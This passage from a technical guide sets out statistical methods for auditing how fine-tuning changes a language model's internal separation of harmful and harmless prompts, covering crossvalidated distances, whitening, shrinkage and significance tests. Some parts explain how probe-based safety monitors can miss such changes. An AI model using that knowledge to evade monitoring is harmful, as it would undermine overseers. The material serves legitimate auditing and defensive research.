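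The second figure isn't exactly zero because an unbiased estimate is right only on average. On the squared scale it is 0.25. With 75 samples per class in each half, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.74 for a single split and, by the same reasoning, about 0.58 for an average over four. So 0.25 is less than half a standard deviation from the true value of zero. Taking the square root makes the error look larger, because the root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number. A root also can't be negative, so estimates of s can't average to zero when the true separation is zero. Auditors should average and compare squared distances, and take roots only at the end, if at all.

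Hai and Li also tested separations above zero, with many dimensions relative to the number of samples. The median error was 8 percent for the cross-fitted estimate and 75 percent for the plug-in estimate. They regard any uncorrected separation as suspect when there are more dimensions than samples. All these results come from artificial data with a known separation. The true separation between two classes of prompts inside a real model is unknown, so the estimate can only be checked indirectly there.

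### Why a probe's score is not enough

Most researchers who want to know whether a model distinguishes two classes train a probe and report how well it does. A common score is the AUC, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If both classes have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, the best possible AUC depends only on the separation:

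AUC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Separation s | Squared distance | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.000 |

Above a separation of about 4, the AUC is close to its maximum of 1. Fine-tuning that cut the separation from 8 to 4 would remove three quarters of the squared distance but lower the AUC by only 0.002, which an auditor watching the probe would not notice.

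Hai and Li found that real models fall high in this range. They tested whether six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, distinguished sentences that differed only in a word for gender, race, religion or age. The AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and trait. The cross-fitted separations ranged from 8.3 to 39.8.

Hai and Li's harder test suggests that differences in separation above the AUC's ceiling are meaningful and don't only reflect a badly estimated covariance. They diluted the data so that only 30 percent of the sentences mentioned the trait, and the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The combinations with larger separations in the undiluted data tended to have higher AUCs in this test, with a rank correlation of 0.85. So the separation had kept information that the first AUC had lost. This shows that the order of the separations is meaningful, but not that a separation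 of 40 is exactly five times one of 8.

The separation also depends heavily on the prompts. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their template sentences, the separation fell by about half or more. For age in GPT-2 Small, it dropped from 18.8 to 7.6 with no change to the model, while the AUC stayed at 1.000. A distance measured with one set of prompts therefore can't be the baseline for a distance measured with another. The AUC fell only for gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the one combination where paraphrasing took the separation below 4. It was 0.984, and the formula predicts 0.977 for a separation of 2.8.

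Accuracy has the same ceiling in neuroscience. In *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations*, Nili, Walther and colleagues (2020) prefer continuous distances because accuracy stops at 100 percent and because counting right and wrong answers discards how clear each answer was. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) had already found accuracy less reliable for comparing brain patterns. Guggenmos (2018), working with magnetic recordings of brain activity, recovered some of the lost reliability by weighting each right or wrong answer by the classifier's confidence, but still recommended the crossvalidated Euclidean distance as the default.

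A high probe score can mean little. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace examined 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose published checkpoints go back to the start of training. They took seven kinds of harmful prompt from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. At each checkpoint, they took the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one and tested how well it separated new prompts from the same datasets. The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near initialisation, when the weights were still close to random, and it stayed near its maximum throughout training.

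A network with random weights can't have learned anything about harm. Maruyama and Pace argue that a few telltale words were enough to separate the datasets. When they had a language model reword the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints and rose unevenly as training continued. The length of the directions grew early in training, then shrank and settled, while the AUROC on the original prompts stayed flat.

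Replacing the probe with a crossnobis distance would solve only half of this problem. A distance has no ceiling, so it would have reflected changes that the AUROC did not. But the telltale words produce a difference in means even in a random network, so the crossnobis distance would have been clearly above zero from the first checkpoint. Only matched prompts would remove this difference. The length of a direction is not a clean measure of separation either, because it is the square root of a plug-in distance and also grows if all the activations grow.

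A probe's AUC needs no estimate of the noise covariance and doesn't change if fine-tuning rescales every activation. When the separation is below about 3, the AUC is sensitive enough to changes in it to be worth reporting next to the distance. Above that, a stable AUC is very weak evidence that a representation is unchanged.

### What a distance of zero means

Unlike a plug-in distance, a crossnobis distance has a meaningful zero. If the true value is zero, the two classes have the same average activation at that layer and token position. An estimate of zero doesn't guarantee that the averages match. In the earlier example of a model with 4,096 dimensions, with 50 prompts per class and 50 parts, a true squared distance of 6 would produce an estimate of zero or below about 6 percent of the time, even though an ideal probe trained on unlimited data would reach an AUC of 0.96. With 500 prompts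 per class, the standard deviation of the estimate when the true distance is zero would be about 0.36 instead of 3.7, and an estimate of zero would rule out a squared distance as large as 6.

Two conditions can have a true distance of zero and still differ in other ways, such as in their spread. Nili and colleagues show that a linear decoder can beat chance on two conditions with the same mean but different spreads by placing its boundary to one side of the narrower distribution. Suppose that along some direction harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 1 and harmful ones a standard deviation of 3, both with a mean of zero. A boundary at 1.5 puts 93 percent of the harmless prompts on one side and 31 percent of the harmful ones on the other, for an accuracy of 62 percent, even though the crossnobis distance is zero. So an auditor who finds a zero distance and a probe with above-chance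 accuracy need not conclude that either result is wrong.

Nili and colleagues consider this insensitivity to spread an advantage in most experiments. If one condition has fewer repetitions than another, its averages scatter more, and a decoder can use that difference to tell the conditions apart even though it is not present in the brain responses themselves. An auditor who averages each topic over four harmful templates but only one harmless template would create the same artefact. But a real difference in spread could matter in an audit, because later layers of the model might use it. The auditor can measure it separately by comparing the traces of the two classes' covariance matrices.

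The other possibility is that averaging hides a real difference. Suppose the average activation is (2, 0) for requests about weapons, (-2, 0) for requests about fraud and (0, 0) for harmless requests. If weapons and fraud requests are merged in equal numbers into one harmful class, that class averages (0, 0) and its distance from the harmless class is zero, even though each kind of harmful request is at a squared distance of 4 from the harmless requests. Measuring each kind separately reveals the difference, which is another reason not to merge categories before calculating distances.

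If the auditor can't name the subgroups, a nonlinear probe might find them, but it needs more data than most audits have. With 300 sentences, Hai and Li compared linear probes with a kernel method and a small neural network in 72 settings. The kernel method never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUC, and the neural network did so in only four settings. In the typical setting, both did worse than the linear probe. The classes tested had large differences in means, so the comparison favoured linear probes and can't show how often a model represents a distinction without a difference in means.

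## Estimating the noise covariance and deciding whether to whiten

The crossnobis formula treats the noise covariance Σ as known, but an auditor has to estimate it, usually from a few hundred prompts in a space with thousands of dimensions. The auditor can also leave Σ out, which gives a crossvalidated Euclidean distance. This distance is still free of noise bias, so the auditor can decide whether to whiten separately from whether to crossvalidate.

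### What whitening does to a distance

If an auditor plots the activations of many harmless prompts on two units, the points form a cloud. The cloud is longer in one direction if one unit varies more than the other, and it tilts if the two units rise and fall together. Whitening rotates the space until the cloud's own axes line up with the coordinate axes, divides each coordinate by the cloud's standard deviation along it, and rotates the space back. The cloud is then round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In matrix form,

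x* = Σ^(−1/2) x.

The squared distance between two whitened averages is δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ, the squared Mahalanobis distance. Per-dimension scaling takes less computation because it divides each unit by its own standard deviation and ignores the covariances. The cloud becomes equally wide along both units but stays tilted.

Suppose the noise variance is 4 on unit 1 and 1 on unit 2, with a covariance of 1.6 (a correlation of 0.8). Three pairs of conditions have the same raw distance:

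| Difference between averages | Squared distance, no whitening | Per-dimension scaling | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| (2, -1) | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 4.25 | 7.4 |

The difference (2, 1) runs along the length of the noise cloud, which makes it hard to detect. For (2, -1), subtracting twice unit 2 from unit 1 cancels most of the shared noise. The result has a variance of 1.6 and the two averages are 4 apart, so the squared noise-normalized distance is 4²/1.6 = 10. With Gaussian noise, the best linear probe would have an AUC of 0.77 for (2, 1) and 0.99 for (2, -1). The raw distance is the same for both differences, and so is the distance after per-dimension scaling.

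Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, finds such combinations. It weights the units by w = Σ⁻¹δ and puts its threshold halfway between the two class averages. The crossnobis distance computes w from one half of the data and measures how far apart the class averages in the other half are along w. Walther therefore calls it the linear discriminant contrast in the workshop slides *Estimating representational dissimilarity measures*. A whitened distance measures how well a linear probe could separate two conditions, while an unwhitened one measures how far apart their averages are, and fine-tuning can change one of these without changing the other.

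### The evidence from brain recordings

Neuroscientists have mostly judged whitening by whether it makes distances more repeatable. They compute an RDM from each of two independent parts of one person's data and correlate the two RDMs. In simulations and four scanner datasets, *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* found that whitening improved this correlation for every type of distance tested, including classifier accuracy.

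*Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG* (Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy, 2018) reached the same conclusion using magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Sixteen people looked at 92 pictures in two sessions while 306 sensors recorded. Whitening raised the correlation between the two sessions' RDMs by 0.07 on average and classifier accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points. Scaling each sensor separately produced much of the gain in reliability, although full whitening added significantly more. The sensors were of two types that record in different units, so some rescaling was likely to help.

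In *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021) then tested whitening on three of their own scanner datasets, using correlation distance, classifier accuracy, and crossvalidated Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances.

| People | Stimuli | Brain region | Scanning runs | Effect on repeatability within a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 striped patterns | First visual area | 12 | Better on all four measures |
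| 14 | 54 photographs of objects | Object-selective visual cortex | 16 (14 for one person) | Better on the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances only |
| 21 | 75 videos of people touching each other or objects | Temporoparietal junction, active in social reasoning | 6 | Worse overall |

With the touch videos, whitening also lowered agreement between people on all four measures. Per-voxel scaling helped less than full whitening did on the striped patterns, but it did no significant harm in any of the three datasets.

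The shortage of runs probably doesn't explain the bad result, because whitening still substantially improved the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances when Ritchie and colleagues cut the striped-pattern data to six runs. The brain region seems to matter more. Whitening improved agreement between people on two measures in early visual cortex for the same touch videos, but it reduced repeatability in a parietal region for the object photographs.

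A likely explanation is that whitening gives more weight to directions with little noise. This makes the distances more repeatable if the conditions really differ along those directions, but worse if the directions contain little besides errors in the covariance estimate. An exploratory analysis loosely fits this explanation, because whitening helped least where the noise covariance between voxels most closely followed their physical distance. Covariance followed distance most closely in the touch-video data, which had been resampled onto a finer grid. Interpolation makes neighbouring voxels nearly redundant, which leaves directions with almost no variance for whitening to magnify, although Ritchie and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the harm.

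Removing noise before calculating distances may be safer than reweighting it. Charest, Kriegeskorte and Kay (2018), in *GLMdenoise improves multivariate pattern analysis of fMRI data*, estimated shared noise from voxels that didn't respond to the task and removed it from the rest of the data. Across 31 people, the average correlation between RDMs from two halves of a person's data rose from 0.46 to 0.61. The same method helped Ritchie and colleagues with the touch videos, where whitening had failed. Before estimating Σ, an auditor can similarly subtract the average shift that each prompt template causes.

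None of these studies used language models. In the scanner studies, the covariance for whitening came from moment-to-moment fluctuations that the task model did not explain, whereas in an audit it comes from the scatter between prompts of the same class. Ritchie and colleagues' Mahalanobis measure is closer to the audit case because it uses the scatter between repeated responses to a condition. Without any further whitening, it produced about as much agreement between people as the whitened Euclidean distance did.

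### More dimensions than prompts

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, each centred on its class average, the data vary along at most 98 directions. The estimated variance along the other 3,998 directions is exactly zero, so the matrix is singular. It can't be inverted because that would mean dividing by zero.

With more prompts than dimensions, the estimated noise covariance can be inverted, but the inverse can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the auditor has 8,192 prompts, twice the number of dimensions. Random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening with this estimate would roughly double the average squared distance.

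Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, avoided the inversion. The paper measures how well 35 language models separate seven concepts, such as credibility and negation, at each layer. Henry rejected Mahalanobis distance because inverting the covariance is numerically unstable in so many dimensions without shrinkage, and chose a simpler measure:

S = |difference between class averages| / √(average total variance within a class).

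This divides every dimension by the same number, so it corrects for overall scale but not the shape of the cloud. Henry acknowledges that two layers with the same S can differ in how well a linear classifier could separate the classes, because a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the total variance.

Rogue dimensions are also a problem for the plain Euclidean distance. In the earlier model, with 4,096 dimensions of variance 1, 50 prompts per class and 50 crossvalidation parts, the estimate has a standard deviation of 3.7 when the true distance is zero. If a single dimension has a variance of 1,000 instead, the standard deviation rises to about 57, and a true squared distance of 50 in the other dimensions would be too small to distinguish from the noise. Per-dimension scaling brings the standard deviation back to about 3.7 and requires only 4,096 variances, with no matrix to invert. It is a sensible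 minimum for language models, whether or not the auditor chooses full whitening.

### Shrinkage and what it can't supply

Shrinkage makes full whitening possible by mixing the estimated covariance S with a simpler matrix. A common formula, which the statisticians Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published in 2004, is

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λmI,

where I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance per dimension and λ is between 0 and 1. The data determine λ:

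λ = min(1, b²/d²), with d² = ‖S − mI‖² and b² = (1/n²) × the sum over prompts k of ‖xₖxₖᵀ − S‖².

Here n is the number of prompts, xₖ is the activation for prompt k minus its class average, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The quantity d² measures how far the estimated cloud is from round, and b² estimates how much of that departure is due to sampling error. If most of it is, λ is close to 1 and the result is nearly round.

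Suppose a model has four dimensions and the few available prompts give variances of 9, 3, 0 and 0 along the cloud's axes. Shrinking these toward their average of 3 with λ = 0.2 changes them to 7.8, 3, 0.6 and 0.6, which makes the matrix invertible. But whitening divides squared differences by these variances, so the two directions with no measured variance get 13 times the weight of the noisiest one. With λ = 0.1, their variance would be 0.3 and their weight would double.

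So when prompts are scarce, λ largely determines how much the unmeasured directions count. If the formula gives λ = 0.2 for one checkpoint and 0.1 for the other, the distance can change even though the averages haven't changed. An auditor can guard against this by using the same number of prompts and the same λ for both checkpoints, and by repeating the comparison with λ halved and doubled. A pseudo-inverse has the opposite problem because it drops the zero-variance directions and so ignores any difference along them.

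The choice of simpler matrix matters too. One rogue dimension with a variance of 100,000 among 4,095 with a variance of 1 raises the average variance to 25. With λ = 0.3, shrinking toward that average would turn a variance of 1 into 8.3, and differences in the ordinary dimensions would nearly disappear. Scaling each dimension before shrinking avoids this. Many neuroscientists instead shrink toward the diagonal of S, which keeps each dimension's own variance. Guggenmos and colleagues found that shrinkage improved every form of noise normalization they tried. Ritchie and colleagues used a related formula, oracle approximating shrinkage, which works better than Ledoit and Wolf's when there are far fewer samples than dimensions.

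### Which prompts should supply the covariance

Guggenmos and colleagues estimated the covariance within each condition and then averaged over conditions, to keep the differences between conditions out of the noise. Skipping this step would ruin an audit. If the auditor pools equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts around one common average, the difference between the classes counts as noise, and a true squared Mahalanobis distance D comes out as

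D / (1 + D/4).

This can never exceed 4. If the squared distance fell by three quarters, from 100 to 25, this value would fall only from 3.8 to 3.4.

The covariance should also come from different prompts than the differences in averages. Crossvalidation works because the product of the two halves' errors averages zero. If the covariance comes from both halves, this product is divided by a variance that depends on both errors, and some of the bias can return. Suppose a few harmful prompts produce extreme activations, all in the same direction. A half with many of these prompts has a class average that is too high, a half with few has one that is too low, and the estimated variance rises with their total number. If each half's error is +1 or -1 with equal probability, and the estimated variance is 3 when both errors are +1, 1 when both are -1, and 2 when they differ, the product of the errors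 still averages zero before division by the variance. After division, it averages 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 - 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, even though the true distance is zero. This wouldn't happen if the activations were perfectly Gaussian and each was centred on the class average of its own half, because the averages and the estimated covariance would then be independent.

The cleanest solution is to estimate Σ from a separate set of calibration prompts from the same classes, with topics that appear in neither half. If there are too few prompts for that, Σ can be estimated from just one half. The expected distance is still zero when the averages match, because the other half's error remains independent of everything else.

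Ordinary web text would be easier to collect in bulk, but the scatter between random web pages could differ from the scatter between harmful requests. A similar mismatch may explain why Guggenmos and colleagues got less reliable distances when they estimated the covariance from the moments before each picture appeared. They think the noise at rest differed from the noise while people were looking at pictures.

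### Directions the model hardly uses

Even with a perfect covariance estimate, whitening can give weight to differences that don't affect the model's behavior. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 20 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and by 0.03 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first difference is 2 standard deviations and adds 4 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The second is 3 standard deviations and adds 9, although it is almost 700 times smaller in raw units.

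A probe could make good use of the second direction, but the model's later layers could do so only if their weights greatly amplify it, which the distance doesn't measure. Fine-tuning that erased the tiny difference would cut the whitened squared distance from 13 to 4 but might not visibly change what the model does. Some differences this small are also close to the limits of the number format. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a dimension with values in that range can't represent a shift of 0.03 in a single activation.

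An auditor can measure how much a result depends on low-variance directions by splitting the whitened distance into contributions from each principal axis of the noise covariance. If most of the change comes from low-variance axes, it is a change in what a probe could read. Showing that the model uses those directions would require an experiment that alters them and observes the model's output. Increasing the shrinkage is a quicker check because it raises the smallest variances most. A change that vanishes when λ goes from 0.1 to 0.3 probably came from low-variance directions. The unwhitened distance is also worth reporting because it gives these directions almost no weight.

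### One covariance or two

In a before-and-after comparison, the auditor can whiten each checkpoint with its own covariance or whiten both with the covariance from before fine-tuning. This choice can determine whether the auditor finds a change. In the table below, each checkpoint has two classes that differ along one direction, and distances are unsquared, in units of standard deviations. Before fine-tuning, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1.

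| After fine-tuning | Each checkpoint's own covariance | Baseline covariance for both |
|---|---|---|
| Averages still 2 apart, spread doubles to 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Averages 1 apart, spread still 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Averages 1 apart, spread halves to 0.5 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

In the first row, the distance falls by half with own whitening (from 4 to 1 in squared distance) and doesn't change with baseline whitening. Both results are correct, because they measure different things. Own whitening measures how well a new linear probe could separate the classes at this checkpoint, and the best possible AUC has dropped from 0.92 to 0.76. Baseline whitening measures whether the averages have moved, in units fixed before fine-tuning, and they haven't.

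The baseline figure could be falsely reassuring if a developer already uses a probe as a monitor. Suppose the monitor's threshold is halfway between the two class averages. It misclassifies 16 percent of prompts before fine-tuning and 31 percent after the spread doubles, even though the averages have not moved.

Whitening each model with its own noise covariance can also hide changes. In the third row, everything has shrunk by half, but the distance is still 2. It would also hide the 9 percent shrinkage in the first example of an audit, which lowered the squared distance from 4.0 to 3.3. Ignoring shrinkage may be right, because most language models rescale an activation before the next layer uses it. But the shrinkage would still affect a monitor with a fixed threshold.

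Baseline whitening also assumes that each direction keeps the same role after fine-tuning. Suppose unit 1 has a standard deviation of 1, unit 2 has a standard deviation of 4, and the classes differ by 2 on unit 1. If fine-tuning swaps the roles of the two units, a new probe could separate the classes as well as before, and whitening with the fine-tuned model's own covariance still gives a difference of 2. Baseline whitening divides the difference by the old standard deviation of unit 2 and gives 0.5. The baseline figure is therefore most useful after light fine-tuning and is meaningless for two unrelated models, even if they have the same number of dimensions.

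Nobody appears to have compared the two choices on fine-tuned language models, so the case for reporting both rests on this arithmetic. When the two figures disagree, the auditor can look for the cause by measuring the class averages and the spread within each class separately, along the direction that best separated the classes before fine-tuning. If the spread has grown but the averages haven't moved, the model now represents prompts of the same class less consistently. If neither has changed much along that direction, the cause lies elsewhere in the covariance, and the auditor should check whether the two figures still differ when λ is changed.

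## Testing whether a distance has changed between two checkpoints

A fine-tuned checkpoint usually keeps the coordinates of its starting model, so an auditor can run the same prompt through both checkpoints and subtract one activation from the other. The title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) indicates that these differences can carry traces of what the training was about. Subtraction can also measure changes that comparing two distances would miss.

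### Three measures of change

Let δ₀ be the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations before fine-tuning, and δ₁ the same difference afterwards. An auditor could measure:

- **The change in separation**, which is the squared distance between the two classes after fine-tuning minus the squared distance before. It detects whether the classes have become easier or harder to tell apart.
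- **The mean shift**, which is the squared distance that one class's average has moved. It detects any movement of that class, including movement that every other class shares.
- **The relative shift**, which is the squared length of r = δ₁ − δ₀. This is the movement of the harmful average minus the movement of the harmless one, so anything that fine-tuning does equally to both classes cancels out.

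Suppose the harmless average starts at (1, 1) and the harmful average at (3, 1), so that the squared distance is 4.

| Harmless average after | Harmful average after | Change in separation | Mean shift of harmful class | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (3, 4) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | -3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the first row, both classes have moved by the same amount in the same direction, as they might if customer-service training added a common offset to all of the model's activations. In the second row, the harmful class has moved halfway toward the harmless one. A comparison of distances would miss the change in the third row, where the classes are as far apart as before but now differ on unit 2 instead of unit 1. A new probe would separate them as well as before, but a monitor that reads unit 1 would no longer detect any difference.

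The measures are related by

change in separation = 2(δ₀ · r) + |r|².

The separation can't change without a relative shift, but a relative shift can leave the separation the same, because the two terms can cancel.

Estimating the change in separation requires one crossnobis distance per checkpoint. No published study appears to have used crossvalidated versions of the other two measures on language models, but an auditor can compute both with the same estimator by replacing the difference between the classes with the shift.

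*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the uncorrected mean shift. It runs benchmark prompts through a base model and several fine-tuned versions, and measures the straight-line distance between their average activations. Its training method usually stayed closer to the base model than standard fine-tuning did. These distances need no correction if they describe only the prompts tested, but as estimates for the wider class of prompts they are biased upward, like any plug-in distance, by an amount that depends on how much the shift varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, each with a noise variance of 1, and the two checkpoints' activations have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. The shift then has a variance of 0.2 per dimension, and with 50 prompts the squared mean shift averages 4,096 × 0.2/50, or about 16, even if the true average hasn't moved.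 A training method that shifts activations less evenly across prompts would therefore appear to move the model further.

The mean shift and the relative shift need the same noise covariance for both checkpoints, because subtracting activations in different units is meaningless. Both shifts would be large even if fine-tuning had only rotated the activation space.

### Before and after in the brain

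Neuroscientists have made the same kind of comparison in people learning finger movements. They can match one person's voxels from week to week, much as auditors can match a model's units before and after fine-tuning.

In *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, Garzón, Helms and colleagues (2023) scanned people weekly while they pressed sequences of chords with the left hand. Thirty-three of them practised some sequences at home, five days a week for six weeks, and a control group of 30 did not. The crossnobis distance between practised and unpractised sequences rose in secondary motor areas but not in primary motor areas. The distance between different practised sequences stayed about the same. These analyses were not preregistered, so they are weaker evidence than the study's planned tests.

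The distance also rose somewhat in the control group, who repeated the "practised" sequences at every weekly scan and saw the others less often. Without that group, the researchers would have attributed the whole increase to home practice. An auditor with only a before and an after checkpoint has no control group and so needs the benign-change baseline described in a later section.

Berlot, Popp and Diedrichsen (2020), in *A critical re-evaluation of fMRI signatures of motor sequence learning*, found a case like the third row of the table. They trained 26 people on six nine-digit sequences for five weeks. When people performed the sequences at a fixed pace, the crossnobis distances between sequences didn't change significantly in any of the chosen regions, but the patterns did change. In a parietal area, the best-fitting correlation between a sequence's pattern in week 1 and its pattern in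 week 2 was 0.37 for practised sequences, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for unpractised ones.

A plain correlation between sessions would not have shown this reliably, because noise lowers correlations. If the practised sequences had produced noisier measurements, their correlation would have dropped even without any reorganisation. Berlot and colleagues therefore modelled the signal and the noise separately and looked for the true correlation that made the data most likely. The crossvalidated shifts address the same problem by multiplying estimates whose errors are independent.

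The result also depended on how people were tested. When Berlot and colleagues asked participants to perform the sequences at full speed, a day after the last paced scan, activity patterns in a premotor area were further apart for practised sequences than for unpractised ones. A safety audit that uses only easy, plainly worded prompts could similarly miss a change.

### How much two distances vary together

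Crossnobis estimates are approximately normal around the true distance. The variance formula given earlier is a special case of the one that Diedrichsen and colleagues derive for the covariance between two estimates. If the estimates are based on differences δᵢ and δⱼ, then

covariance = 4vᵢⱼ(δᵢ · δⱼ) + 2vᵢⱼ²P × M/(M − 1),

where P and M are again the numbers of dimensions and crossvalidation parts, and vᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors of the two measured differences in any one dimension. The test for a difference between two distances is then

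z = (second estimate − first estimate) / √(variance of first + variance of second − 2 × covariance).

An absolute value of z above 1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

The variance depends on the true distances, which are unknown, so the auditor has to assume values for them. When Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated brain scans in which two distances were equal and above zero, calculating the variance as if both were zero gave false positives 9 percent of the time instead of 5. Estimates of larger distances vary more, so assuming zero understated the noise. Using the average of the two estimates as the common true distance brought the rate back to 5 percent.

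The simulation compared two distances within one scan. To use the formula on two checkpoints, an auditor can treat harmful-before, harmless-before, harmful-after and harmless-after as four conditions and whiten them all with the same covariance. The last term under the root matters here because both checkpoints process the same prompts. If the sample includes several unusually blatant harmful requests, both distances will be too large, and subtracting one from the other will cancel much of the error.

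Suppose the distance falls from 40 to 34 in the model with 4,096 dimensions, 50 prompts per class and 50 parts. If the errors at the two checkpoints were independent, the change of -6 would have a standard error of 6.2 and z would be about -1. If the errors in each dimension have a correlation of 0.9 between checkpoints, the standard error is 2.5 and z is -2.4. An auditor who ignored the pairing would use the larger standard error and miss the change.

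These figures assume perfect whitening. In simulations by Diedrichsen and colleagues, distances varied more than they would under perfect whitening, because some noise correlation remained after whitening with an estimated covariance. Their full formula multiplies the variance by tr(R²)/P, where R is the noise covariance left after whitening and tr is the trace. This factor is 1 if whitening is perfect, but could be much larger when there are far more dimensions than prompts. R is also hard to estimate, so it is safer to have a second method that doesn't depend on R.

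### Resampling the prompts

The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by imitating the choice of prompts:

1. From the N topics in the audit, draw N at random with replacement, so that some topics appear twice or more and others not at all. Each topic brings all its prompts, harmful and harmless, with their activations from both checkpoints.
2. Calculate the distance at each checkpoint from these topics and subtract.
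3. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is a 95 percent interval for the change.

Drawing a topic's before and after activations together preserves their shared error and avoids the wide interval that comes from treating the checkpoints as independent. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to translation quality, comparing scores for the same passage under two conditions so that differences between passages cancel.

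Resampling topics can bias a crossvalidated distance. If a topic appears twice in a resample, one copy may be multiplied by the other, which squares the topic's error as in a plug-in distance. Averaged over resamples, the estimate then exactly equals the plug-in distance, which is about 164 too high in the model with 4,096 dimensions. Skipping products between copies of the same topic avoids this bias, as does splitting the topics into halves before resampling within each half.

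Even then, the interval can be too wide. The bootstrap roughly triples the second term of the variance formula, which comes from noise multiplied by noise, but gets the first about right. In a high-dimensional model with few prompts, the second term dominates, and the interval can be up to 1.7 times as wide as it should be. The extra width will sometimes keep the auditor from confirming a real change, but it won't cause extra false alarms. The second term shrinks faster than the first as the auditor adds topics, so the problem fades.

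The auditor can use a simpler test for the relative shift. If the harmful and harmless averages have moved together, swapping the labels "before" and "after" for a random selection of topics should make little difference to the relative shift. The auditor repeats this random swap a few thousand times and checks whether the real relative shift exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones. The test assumes that topics scatter symmetrically around the common movement.

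### Counting the same evidence more than once

Hai and Li measured how often a test gives false positives when it treats repeated splits of the same data as new evidence. They ran their whole probing procedure on artificial activations that carried no information about the labels, so every detection was false. The procedure trained and tested probes on five different splits of one sample. When they treated the five scores as independent and divided the standard error by √5, the false positive rate was 22 to 37 percent instead of the nominal 5 percent. The highest rate came from a deliberately faulty setting with duplicated sentences, but the rate reached 32 percent without them.

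Without the division by √5, the false-positive rate fell but was still 7 to 11 percent in the sound settings. The standard formula assumes a fixed probe and new data, but in cross-validation each probe learns from labels that other probes are tested on. This widened the spread of scores by a factor of 1.17 to 1.31. Hai and Li chose to multiply the standard error by 1.4, which brought the rate to between 2 and 4 percent. This factor is specific to their procedure, but an auditor using a different procedure can run the same check on noise with little effort.

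Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, turned the spread between repeated runs into a rule. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Chanin ran standard quality tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed of the test. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two single-run scores is

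2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. For one probing test, s was 0.002 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.008. Another test removes parts of the dictionary and measures the damage to a probe. Its average score was 0.094 and its smallest reliable difference was 0.083, so noise alone can make two runs differ by nearly as much as the average score.

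Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. The general formula gives about 2.3s for three runs per checkpoint and 1.5s for five. Chanin's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from that formula and would flag too many false differences.

This threshold accounts only for randomness in the test. A difference below it can't be interpreted, but one above it could still come from the choice of prompts or from the training run. When Chanin trained four variants of an autoencoder from three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores distinguished differences between the variants from variation between seeds and between successive snapshots of a run. For a crossnobis distance, an auditor can eliminate the randomness of splitting by averaging over all pairs of topics.

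### How many prompts a test needs

If a probe finds no distinction after fine-tuning, the distinction may be gone, or the test may have been too small to find it. Hai and Li derive a threshold for telling these apart. They consider the case in which only a fraction α of the inputs carries the signal and the rest look the same in both classes. An audit of harmful requests would be in this position if many of its prompts were too ambiguous for the model to tell which class they belonged to. For a separation s, measured in standard deviations, the number of held-out inputs needed is approximately

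n ≈ (2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (sα))²,

where z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level and z₂ is 1.282 for a 90 percent chance of detection. With a separation of 1 and half the inputs carrying the signal, this is (2.05 × 2.926/0.5)², or about 144.

The approximation is slightly optimistic here. Hai and Li's exact law for the best possible AUC is

AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

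which gives 0.634 in this example. When there is nothing to detect and the classes are equal in size, the AUC has a standard deviation of √((n + 1)/(3n²)). The excess of 0.134 over chance has to be at least 2.926 of these, which requires about 160 inputs.

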